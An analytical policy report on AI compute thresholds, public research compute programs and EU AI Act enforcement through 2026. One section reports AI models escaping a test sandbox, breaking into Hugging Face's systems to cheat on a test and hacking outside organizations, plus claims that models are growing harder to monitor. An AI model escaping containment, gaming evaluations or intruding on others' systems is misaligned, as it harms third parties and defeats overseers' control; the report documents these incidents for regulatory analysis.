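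The UK's Labour government, elected in July 2024, promised binding requirements for companies developing the most powerful models. Within weeks it shelved £500 million that its predecessor had promised for the AI Research Resource and £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying that nobody had budgeted for either. In January 2025 it announced that it would expand the resource twentyfold by 2030, and it later revived the Edinburgh supercomputer. It had still not introduced the promised bill by the end of 2025.

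British ministers cut public compute when they promised an AI law and expanded it as the law became less likely, which is not what they would have done if they had regarded compute as compensation for regulation. The better explanation is the state of the public finances in the summer of 2024, followed by a decision that AI would help the economy grow.

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill. The act would have regulated "high-impact" systems based on their use, with no threshold for training compute. In April 2024 the government announced a C$2.4 billion AI package, including C$2 billion for computing power and C$5.1 million for the office that would enforce the act. For a time, Canada was planning a combination of AI rules and compute funding similar to Europe's.

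The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended at Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request. A month earlier, the government had divided the C$2 billion for compute into up to C$700 million to encourage private data centers, up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies buy computing time. The next government kept this strategy and added money for public AI infrastructure in its 2025 budget. As in the United States, the compute program continued after the regulatory effort ended, but the Canadian bill had never become law, so its end did not release companies from any existing requirements.

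In March 2024, India approved an AI mission of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion), much of it for subsidized GPUs. It has relied on existing laws and voluntary guidelines rather than a compute threshold.

### Two policies that don't need each other

Governments can evidently justify public compute programs without restricting frontier AI. British, Canadian and Indian officials gave much the same reasons for their programs as the Americans and Europeans: universities could not afford enough chips, start-ups depended on foreign cloud companies, and ministers feared falling behind. Those reasons were enough to secure billions in public money where frontier developers had no binding duties. The Illinois bill suggests that legislators can approve such duties without offering compute.

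| Place | Duties above a compute threshold | Public compute | What happened when one half moved alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force January 2026 | Left out of the 2026 budget | Duties continued, and the state proposed stronger ones |
| New York | In force January 2027 | Funded from 2024 | Compute began long before the duties |
| South Korea | In force January 2026 | GPUs funded in 2025 | Neither half has failed |
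| United Kingdom | None by the end of 2025 | Funded from 2023 | Ministers cut and restored compute without passing a law |
| Canada | None; a broader AI bill died in January 2025 | C$2 billion plan from 2024 | The compute plan continued |

This weakens the bargain reading but doesn't disprove it. A government can trade something it would have provided anyway, and may prefer to because the offer requires no extra spending. But the other side would have to not know that the compute was coming regardless. That is hard to believe of France, which already expected a European supercomputer, or of the companies that followed the long campaign for the NAIRR.

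There are also too few cases to conclude much from counting them, and a single change in classification matters. Besides the EU and the short-lived federal package, three places have both halves in law, and one of those three has no money for its compute program. California would drop off the list if a working computer were required, and Canada would have been on it until 2025 if broader AI bills counted.

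The cases are also not independent. The 10^26 figure in the 2023 order reappears in California, New York, South Korea and the federal draft, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft closely follows the state laws. Supporters of public compute also borrow from each other. CalMatters cited Empire AI and the British resource in making the case for CalCompute, and Empire AI later joined the CalCompute consortium. Several governments may therefore have adopted similar pairs because one idea spread, rather than because each decided separately that the two belong together. If the first pair came from a bargain, later governments could have copied both halves without knowing about it or needing one of their own.

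A British government with a large majority can pass a law or fund a computer without making many concessions to win votes, while American sponsors of a bill must often persuade members of the other party. Governments with few frontier developers in their jurisdiction have less to regulate, which could explain why Canada and India lack a threshold. That explanation fits Britain less well, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

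For these reasons, what happened within each jurisdiction over time is better evidence than the number of jurisdictions with both policies or only one. California is the most useful case because so little else changed when the state declined to fund CalCompute. If its legislature eased the duties because the state had not provided the computers, or a company demanded that it do so, that would support the bargain reading more than five more governments adopting both policies.

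## Enforcement records and model counts: how the thresholds fared

A compute threshold can cover few models while it is in force, and even one that covers the right models can fail to change how their developers behave. The American federal threshold lasted less than fifteen months, and no company is known to have released a model above it in that time. The EU's threshold is still law and dozens of models probably exceed it, but the European Commission has been able to enforce the attached duties only since August 2026.

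### The American reporting duty

The Commerce Department had until January 28, 2024 to begin requiring reports under Biden's order. The next day, the White House announced that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful AI systems report safety test results and other information. It did not name the companies or publish their reports. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the reporting requirement lasted about a year at most.

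In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs the chip export controls, proposed a permanent rule. It would have required companies to report each quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months, and to answer the bureau's follow-up questions. The bureau had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order, and the proposal went no further.

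*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to monitor and control AI chips, credits the order with showing that a government can run a reporting rule based on compute, but notes that the accuracy and completeness of such reports remain untested. Even this qualified credit seems generous, because Commerce never finished the rule that would have made reporting routine. Without the reports, outsiders cannot tell whether any company left something out or whether officials acted on what they learned.

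### The first model above 10^26 FLOP

Some accounts of the order hold that no model reached 10^26 operations before Trump revoked it. Data from the research group Epoch AI seem at first to support this. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3 as the first model in its dataset above that level. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, a few weeks after the revocation.

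But the order required companies to report training runs, including planned ones, whether or not they had released a model. xAI had finished pre-training Grok-3 by January 2025. Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and rates the estimate as high-precision, so the run would have reached 10^26 FLOP less than a quarter of the way through.

The hardware gives a rough date. xAI's first 100,000 H100 chips were ready in early September 2024. Each can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so at 40% of peak speed the cluster would have needed

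10^26 / (10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds,

or 29 days, to reach the threshold. The rest of the run would have taken more than three months at the same speed, and more than seven weeks at twice the speed. Grok-3 therefore very probably passed 10^26 operations before the end of 2024, while the order was in force. The cluster itself had a theoretical maximum of about 10^20 operations per second, the level at which the order required owners to report it. If xAI filed any reports, they are not public.

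Epoch AI's list has only one other model above 10^26, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 from May 2025, with a "speculative" estimate of 1.5 × 10^26. Trump revoked the order just as the largest training runs were reaching its threshold. The order had almost nothing to cover, so its record is weak evidence of whether a threshold of 10^26 works. The state and Korean laws that use the same number will be a better test.

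### A threshold set by classified tests

The order Trump signed in June 2026 selects models by testing what they can do. The White House science office, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's cybersecurity agency and others had 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The National Security Agency then consults them and decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

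The order encourages developers of these models to give the government access 30 days before public release, and to give selected operators of critical infrastructure some early access. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. Trump put off signing that version for two weeks after companies complained of overregulation, and the final order prohibits licensing or preclearance requirements. Officials had become more worried about hacking that spring, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved very good at finding software vulnerabilities.

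The main weakness of compute thresholds is that a model can acquire a dangerous ability with less training than regulators expected. Testing for the ability avoids this problem, but officials need a finished or nearly finished model to test. A developer can usually tell before the final training run starts that it will cross a compute threshold. The 30 days of access for testing begin after training, when the company has a release date in mind.

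Developers cannot check their models against a secret benchmark, as they can against a threshold of 10^26 operations, and researchers outside government cannot count the covered models. But secrecy makes it harder to train a model to do well or badly on the test, which matters if coverage depends on the score.

The bigger difference is that cooperation is voluntary under the 2026 order, whereas the 2023 order put a legal duty on anyone above a crude threshold. The 2026 order targets dangerous models more precisely, and a company that wants good relations with Washington will probably cooperate, but the order gives officials no way to stop a release by one that refuses.

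### Europe's enforcement powers and staff

Under the European Commission's timeline, the duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, without fines, and enforcement began on August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to inspect models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

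Few people are available to use these powers, though reports differ on the number. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in the unit that would evaluate models. Three days later, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. In late September, the New York Times still found only about 40 people in the AI safety unit, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The new staff may not have started yet, or they may have gone to other units, since the office also supervises copyright and labeling rules. By any of these counts, the office has a few dozen specialists to examine developers that each have far more staff and know their own models much better.

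Developers also lack an official technical standard for general-purpose models. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked Europe's standards bodies to write one. It points developers to its code of practice instead, but only an official standard would create a legal presumption that a company complies.

### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its powers in late August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that it had sent formal questions to some developers of the "most advanced" models, but did not name them. It asked how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of their models after release.

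Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with copyright rules. Many had published little or nothing about their training data, although the act requires a summary. Those duties apply to general-purpose models of all sizes, so the first wave of enforcement reached more companies under them than under the duties triggered by the compute threshold.

A company must answer a formal request from the Commission. If it doesn't, the Commission can send another and then fine it for failing to respond. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or tell the company to take specific measures. As a last resort, it can fine the company for breaking the rules.

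Two incidents from July made the questions more urgent. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a secure test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw in another company's software. The models then broke into Hugging Face's systems, which host AI models, to cheat on the test. Ten days later, Anthropic said that its own models had hacked into three outside organizations during testing.

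By October 9 the Commission had demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic provide information about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had decided the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. The August questions dealt with the same subjects, so OpenAI and Anthropic may already have been among their unnamed recipients.

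In November the Commission asked both companies more questions. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that officials were preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after enforcement began, the public record consists of questions. No fine had been reported and no formal investigation had opened by December 6.

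### Whether the act covers a model that escapes during testing

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubt about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes a test environment. The act exempts research and, generally, testing before release. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Commission has no authority over a model under test until they put it on the market.

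People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The act offers some support for this, because developers of models with systemic risk must consider risks that arise during development as well as in use. Stan reports that the OpenAI models included Sol, the company's flagship. If customers were already using the same model when it escaped, the argument would be easier to make, because OpenAI would find it harder to describe the model as a research prototype.

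The duty to report incidents has similar gaps. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the act. It filed no formal report on the later RubyGems security incident, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*), although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Developers must report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

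No one in these reports disputes that OpenAI's or Anthropic's models exceed 10^25 FLOP. The threshold identified the developers to watch, as intended. The legal difficulty is when the duties begin and what they require, and changing the number would not solve it.

### How many models exceed 10^25 FLOP

In spring 2026, counts of models above the EU threshold ranged from 12 to more than 30. The higher figure matches Epoch AI's list of 33 publicly disclosed models, the latest from mid-2025. To compile the list, Epoch AI's researchers estimated the training compute of recent releases by large developers, high scorers on public benchmarks, and popular downloads on Hugging Face.

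The researchers had to estimate training compute because most developers don't publish it. For nine of the 33 models, they had enough detail about the design or the hardware to rate their estimate high-precision. They rated 14 more low-precision and ten speculative. Eight of the speculative ones have no figure and are listed because they outperform models known to be large, or because their developers had enough chips.

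When details were missing for a language model, the researchers usually estimated its training compute from its test scores. They did this by fitting a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute was known. To check the method, they hid the true compute of known models and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

That is a large error for a model near the threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the EU threshold, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, well above it. Epoch AI used the same method to estimate 1.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3 Opus. With an error of average size, the true figure could be as low as 7 × 10^24 or as high as 3.5 × 10^25.

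The researchers also name 22 models that they believe are below 10^25 FLOP but cannot rule out. The same data therefore support very different totals:

| What to count | Total |
|---|---|
| Models with high-precision estimates | 9 |
| Developers with at least one listed model | 12 |
| Models with high- or low-precision estimates | 23 |
| All listed models | 33 |
| Listed models plus those not ruled out | 55 |

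The number of developers equals the lowest published count, though this may be a coincidence. For a regulator with a few dozen specialists, the number of developers is arguably more useful than the number of models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models, so the AI Office could learn about more than half of them by dealing with three companies.

None of these totals is the number of models with duties under the AI Act. Every released model on the list came out before August 2025 and so has until August 2027 to comply. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was still in training when the researchers listed it, and some Chinese models may never go on sale in the EU. The list leaves out models that companies keep for internal use, and it does not count refined versions of a listed model separately, though a regulator might. Only the official list of models with systemic risk, which the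 act requires the Commission to publish, could settle the legal count.

Counts above 10^26 FLOP are smaller and even less certain. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about ten notable models above that level by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its slowest scenario has about ten by 2027, and its fastest has about 80. The projection counts only publicly known models that meet Epoch's criteria for being notable, such as setting a record or having many users. Almost every model near the frontier is notable, but of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP, only 156 met the criteria. As the frontier moves further above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, counts of notable models will miss more of the models that exceed it.

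### The review of the EU threshold

The Commission made reviewing the compute threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note from February described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave low priority to revising the other criteria for systemic risk. This order is questionable because the Commission would use those criteria to justify designating a dangerous model that used less compute than the threshold.

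By April, experts and several EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months and described a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable. A developer that plans a training run months ahead wants to know what duties it will have when the run ends.

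The Digital Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, and the summary published by the European Parliament and Council of the EU mentions no change to the compute threshold. In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed the EU threshold as 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission does not appear to have announced a decision on the threshold since.

Raising the EU threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025, would have left only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 above it at the time, out of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate. The presumption would no longer have covered OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25, or any Google or Meta model with a figure. It would also have excluded both listed models from Mistral, a company based in France, which had wanted a higher threshold during the negotiations.

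The largest runs have grown since then, so the same change would exclude fewer leading developers now. The Commission could also designate any important model that fell below the new threshold, but the AI Office has little staff time for this. Setting the threshold somewhat too low mostly means extra paperwork for a few companies, while setting it too high leaves officials to spot dangerous models themselves.

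### Criticisms of compute as a measure

Critics of the thresholds complain that regulators rely on companies' own figures. According to Ansari's study of hardware, no government has an independent technical means of checking those figures or of discovering a training run that a company never disclosed. In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about their compute use and test results.

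Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much power, for billing. In one set of experiments, software that analyzed such signals identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested the software against a customer trying to disguise the work, and it is less accurate when a developer splits training among several providers.

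Compute figures would be harder to falsify if chips counted their own operations. The H100 already has internal counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and the firmware gives access to them, so someone determined could probably tamper with them. One estimate is that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough data centers. Regulators who want to check these figures this decade will have to rely mainly on billing records, power use and whistleblowers.

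Errors and dishonesty matter most close to the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so a developer could honestly report a model of up to about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP as below 10^25. Six models on Epoch AI's list have estimates between those two figures, and none comes from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or xAI. The largest developers would have to understate their compute by a factor of several to escape the presumption. The complaint about self-reporting is therefore a stronger argument for checking companies' claims about their safety tests than for checking their compute figures, because a small omission in safety results can hide a serious problem.

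Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate, which also brings more models over the threshold each year unless regulators raise it. Growth has been less regular among the very largest models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used less compute to pre-train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although the researchers expected GPT-6 to resume the upward trend. If GPT-4.5 was below 10^26 FLOP, as Epoch AI lists it, OpenAI would have needed a great deal of post-training to bring GPT-5 above that level. Regulators who raised the threshold by extrapolating a trend could therefore have missed a leading company's newest model.

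The most serious criticism is that the thresholds do not count compute used after training. Ansari's *Beyond Training* finds this true of both the EU threshold and the revoked American one. A developer could stay below the threshold by training a smaller model and using more compute to run it, and still have an equally capable system.

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept this, but reply that compute is only meant to be a first filter. That is a reasonable answer for the EU, where developers' duties extend to what happens after training. The Commission's August questions, for example, covered how developers monitor the use of their released models. Leaving later compute out of the threshold affects which models are covered, but not what a covered developer must do. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP.

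The reply is weaker where compute is the only criterion for coverage. California's law would impose no frontier duties for a small model with powerful abilities, however much compute its users used to run it. The gap may be narrow for now, because the systems that alarmed officials in 2026 came from developers that also do very large training runs. It will widen if smaller developers learn to get the same results by using more compute after training.

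### Effects on what companies do

OpenAI's notification of the Hugging Face breach is the clearest sign that a threshold has affected a company's conduct. The act gave OpenAI a legal reason to tell the AI Office. But OpenAI also disclosed the breach publicly, so officials would have heard about it anyway. The RubyGems case shows that much still depends on a company's own view of what is serious.

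Some effects may be hard to see. Virkkunen said the Commission didn't need to send the August questions to every developer, because it had been in close contact with some of them for months. Companies may have improved their security or given evaluators more access during those conversations. They also had other reasons to do so, including embarrassment over the summer's incidents and pressure from customers, and outsiders can't easily separate these causes.

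Model counts don't show whether developers take their duties seriously, because the number of models above 10^25 FLOP will rise either way as chips get cheaper. A model that passes the threshold is also not necessarily dangerous. Avoidance would be hard to detect from the counts too. Developers who wanted to escape the duties would produce a cluster of models just below the threshold, but compute estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two, so a cluster at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would look much like one at 1.5 × 10^25.

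The replies from OpenAI and Anthropic should contain better evidence, because the Commission asked both companies what they had changed since the incidents. It has not yet published the replies. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from Ursula von der Leyen's party, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

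## Program records of the US research resource

The reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 order left almost no public record, but the research program launched by the same order has left a substantial one. The National Science Foundation (NSF) publishes the title, leader and allocation of each National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) project, and its staff have explained to applicants how selection works. These records show fairly clearly who received computing time. They are less clear about how much each recipient got, and least clear about whether the program narrowed the gap between universities and industry.

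### What the partners contribute

The NAIRR pilot combines computers that the government already pays for with services donated by companies and nonprofits. According to NSF, by early 2026 the pilot involved 13 federal agencies besides NSF and 28 nongovernmental partners.

Most of the agencies offer data or expertise rather than computing power. NASA, for example, supplies datasets and tutorials, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology advises on testing and risk management. The public computing power comes mainly from NSF-funded supercomputers at universities. At first, it also came from Summit, a Department of Energy supercomputer.

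The private pledges vary widely. Nvidia promised $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing on its DGX Cloud, and Microsoft promised $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud. Another partner offered one million GPU-hours, enough to run about 114 GPUs for a year. Anthropic offered ten researchers working on climate change access to its Claude model. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society.

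These donations make it less likely that AI companies accepted regulation in the hope of selling compute to a public program, since many of them are donors in the pilot. Donating may bring them goodwill and future customers, but that would be a small benefit in exchange for accepting new legal duties.

Donors can also stop giving. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a set of slides for applicants, listed Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as "on pause" in September 2025. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) still listed all three that way in January 2026. Neither set of slides includes a reason, and the companies may have delivered everything they had promised. Either way, new applicants could no longer use the service behind the largest private pledge.

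### How researchers get an allocation

An applicant submits a proposal of up to three pages. At least two reviewers judge whether the project fits the pilot's focus areas, whether the method is feasible, whether the team is ready to start, and whether the amount of compute requested is justified. A committee with a member from every resource provider then matches the successful projects to machines, and may change the amount or the machine. Applicants should hear within three months and, if successful, get access one to three weeks later. They then have 12 months to use the allocation and must make their results public.

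Researchers who only want to test their code can apply for a smaller start-up allocation, which lasts up to three months and takes about two weeks to approve. Teachers apply separately for computing time for their courses. All users must work through an organization based in the United States, and some companies are eligible.

The focus areas changed after the first call for proposals. In 2024, the NAIRR Pilot said it was especially interested in "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", a phrase from the title of Biden's order. By September 2025, the first item on its list combined AI methods for scientific discovery with "interpretability, security and trust". The rest of the list included automation, simulation, sensitive data, open-source tools and training. The order had only loosely linked the pilot to its safety aims, and that link weakened further, although researchers could still get compute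 to study safety.

### How large an allocation is

The NAIRR Pilot sets no upper limit on requests, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the sample requests that staff show applicants vary widely in size. One, which Michael and Middelkoop label "excellent", is for 50,000 GPU-hours, plus 25,000 hours on Intel's AI chips, to train models about 200 times. That is equivalent to running about six GPUs and three Intel chips for a year. Another is for $16,000 in OpenAI credits and no chip time, to answer questions from visitors to a public data service. A third would give a course with 150 students 3,000 GPU-hours, or 20 per student.

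The pilot's managers do not seem to have published an average, but the number of chips gives a rough ceiling. In September 2025, Michael and Middelkoop listed 1,360 federally supported chips of Nvidia's H100 generation. Running without a break for a year, they would supply

1,360 × 8,760 hours ≈ 11.9 million GPU-hours.

The pilot has supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, or about 360 a year. An equal share for each would be about 33,000 GPU-hours, less than the output of four GPUs running for a year.

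The true average from these chips must be lower, because the pilot shares the machines with other scientists. *Investing in the Future of Research*, from ACCESS, an NSF program that allocates supercomputer time, reports that two of the machines, Delta and DeltaAI, provide pilot projects with the equivalent of 2.6 million A100 GPU-hours a year. If one H100 does the work of two A100s, the chips listed for those machines could deliver more than four times that amount. Older chips and donated credits add to what researchers receive, but large allocations to a few projects leave less for everyone else.

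### Users, applications and rejections

The pilot made its first awards on May 6, 2024 (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2024), to 35 projects. MeriTalk reported that NSF's director said at the time that another 50 projects had received positive reviews, but the pilot did not yet have the resources to support them.

The main sources for the next year are *One Year In* and *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025). The first is by OpenMined, a nonprofit partner that makes privacy software, and the second is a presentation by the director of the office that runs the program. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* gives a count from later in 2025, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* gives one from early 2026. The latest count is in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), an announcement by the San Diego Supercomputer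 Center.

| Date | Recipients so far | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 35 projects | MeriTalk |
| Early 2025 | More than 250 research projects and 22 classroom awards | OpenMined |
| April 2025 | 350 approved projects | Antypas |
| Second half of 2025 | More than 400 research teams | Tech Brew |
| Early 2026 | More than 600 research teams and 6,000 students | NSF |
| September 2026 | About 900 research teams and educators | Bruch |

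The rows are not strictly comparable, because some count projects, some count teams, and the last includes teachers. When NSF announced the operations center in September 2026, it reported more than 800 research projects, which is consistent with Bruch's 900. By either figure, the total more than doubled after April 2025. The pilot also spread from 40 states in early 2025 to all 50 a year later.

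Much less information is available about unsuccessful applicants. By April 2025 the pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects, so at most about 58% had succeeded. The rest included rejections and requests still under review. NSF does not appear to have published a rejection rate or a later total for applications.

Researchers had requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours by early 2025, according to OpenMined. The 1,360 H100-class chips would need more than eight years to supply that much, or about four years if applicants were counting hours on the slower A100. The figure measures what researchers asked for, and the positively reviewed projects left waiting in 2024 suggest that many could not get it. OpenMined nevertheless took the figure as a sign that compute was available and that access to data was the real obstacle.

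Antypas also reported that 80% of the partners' resources were in use. This probably means that most of the donated services had users, but it doesn't show how many of their allocated hours those users consumed.

Major research universities (classified as "R1") made 69% of the requests, other universities 22%, and nonprofits 5%. These shares are a little disappointing because the pilot was intended partly for institutions with few computers of their own, although R1 universities employ many of the country's AI researchers.

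### How the pilot outlived the order

President Trump's revocation of Biden's order did not close any part of the pilot, because the order had given it no budget and many of its computers already belonged to existing NSF programs. The new administration then supported the pilot in its budget request for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025 (NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). It did so even though the same request would have cut NSF's total budget by 57%.

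NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* invited proposals for a permanent operations center, citing the recommendation in Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* reported that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026. The pilot continued while NSF chose an operator.

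On September 1, 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would lead the operations center, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. They will run a single web portal, coordinate resource providers, train and support users, and take over functions from the pilot. The tasks Bruch lists do not include buying chips. The operations center will make existing machines easier to use, but other budgets will have to fund any increase in computing power.

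The center will also set up a user forum. Researchers have had little formal influence over allocations so far, because the matching committee consists of resource providers. A forum would be an improvement, but giving feedback would leave researchers with less influence than users had in the lasting arrangements that Elinor Ostrom studied, where users helped change the rules.

### The $35 million and the $400 million

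NSF awarded the San Diego center $35 million over five years, or about $7 million a year. In 2025, Tech Brew had reported that NSF planned to spend $35 million a year for up to five years, or up to $175 million in total. The lower figure comes from the center's own account of the award, which is better evidence than a news report about a plan. Tech Brew's reporter most likely mistook the total for a yearly amount, though NSF could have reduced its plans before making the award.

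Congress's final agreement provided $30 million for the NAIRR in fiscal 2026, according to *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science organizations. A figure of about $400 million in added funding is therefore also wrong. A Senate committee had proposed the same $30 million in July 2025, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). An extra $400 million would have exceeded the total fiscal 2025 spending of the office that runs the NAIRR, which was $249 million according to NSF (2026).

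The error may come from a different program. According to Skinner, NSF has announced $400 million over four years for 20 "AI-programmable cloud laboratories". These may benefit researchers who use AI to run experiments, but the money is not for the NAIRR.

The government spends more than the $30 million on compute for researchers, since NSF pays for many of the machines separately. NSF is also building the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a project of about $457 million led by the Texas center. The facility will serve NAIRR users, and NSF expects it to open in fiscal 2027. NSF has also announced $100 million for state and regional AI hubs.

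Future funding is uncertain. In its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), NSF promises to take the NAIRR beyond the pilot stage, but asks for $655 million for all of the agency's AI work, about a third less than in fiscal 2025. Congress rejected most of the cuts proposed for fiscal 2026 and may reject these too.

### The CREATE AI Act

Congress still has not established the NAIRR in law, so a future NSF director or administration could close it more easily than a program that has its own statute. The CREATE AI Act would establish it in law.

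Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in the House in March 2025. Two senators from each party reintroduced it in the Senate on April 29, 2026, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*. The Senate bill would place the NAIRR in the NSF office that already runs it and have an outside organization, chosen competitively, operate it. NSF has since set up much the same arrangement without waiting for the bill to pass.

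The full House Science Committee has passed the House version, according to its page *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026), dated June 22. Neither full chamber appears to have passed the bill yet. Even if both did, Congress would still have to provide money each year.

Obernolte has proposed a permanent NAIRR both in a separate bill and in the draft Great American AI Act, which also includes duties for frontier developers. He would have had little reason to propose it separately if he had seen public compute as a concession in exchange for regulation.

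### Whether compute is what researchers lack

The case for the NAIRR depends on the claim that a shortage of compute holds back academic research, and surveys support that claim only in part. In 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a survey of more than 400 AI researchers, many of whom said talent limited them more than compute did. In 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions about their access to GPUs. About two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power three or lower out of five.

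Both results can be true, because a laboratory may be short of GPUs and still find it harder to hire people who can use them well. Both surveys are now dated. CSET published its survey before the pilot existed, and the second survey had a small sample, so neither can establish how many academics lack compute in 2026.

NSF put similar questions to potential users in early 2024. *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024) includes some interim replies. One respondent wrote, "We barely have enough to train the smallest models." Another said their group needed only computation, because it could solve its own technical problems. A third, just starting to use AI, needed "a lot of guidance". Such a survey mostly attracts people who already want help, so it is better evidence of what kinds of help they need than of how many people need it.

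The closest successor from 2025 is a survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, in which 85% of respondents named lack of funding as a top barrier, Tech Brew reported. The respondents were independent researchers who study technology rather than academics who build AI models. Funding can pay for staff or chips, so the result does not show which is scarcer. No survey from 2026 seems to have repeated the earlier questions with a comparable sample.

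The distinction between talent and compute has mattered more since NSF began terminating grants in April 2025. Some of the canceled grants funded AI work, including deepfake detection, according to Government Executive. A pilot allocation gives a research group machine time but does not pay its students, so a professor who receives 50,000 GPU-hours but loses a grant may have nobody to use them.

### Whether the gap with industry narrowed

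In 2024 CSET estimated the computing power of the pilot's initial resources at 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second, equivalent to about 5,000 H100 chips. By some estimates, Meta and Microsoft had each bought more than 150,000 H100s. The Summit supercomputer provided 87.5% of the pilot's total, but pilot projects could use it only part of the time, and the Department of Energy planned to retire it that October. CSET said it was unclear how much the pilot would help close the gap between academics and well-resourced companies.

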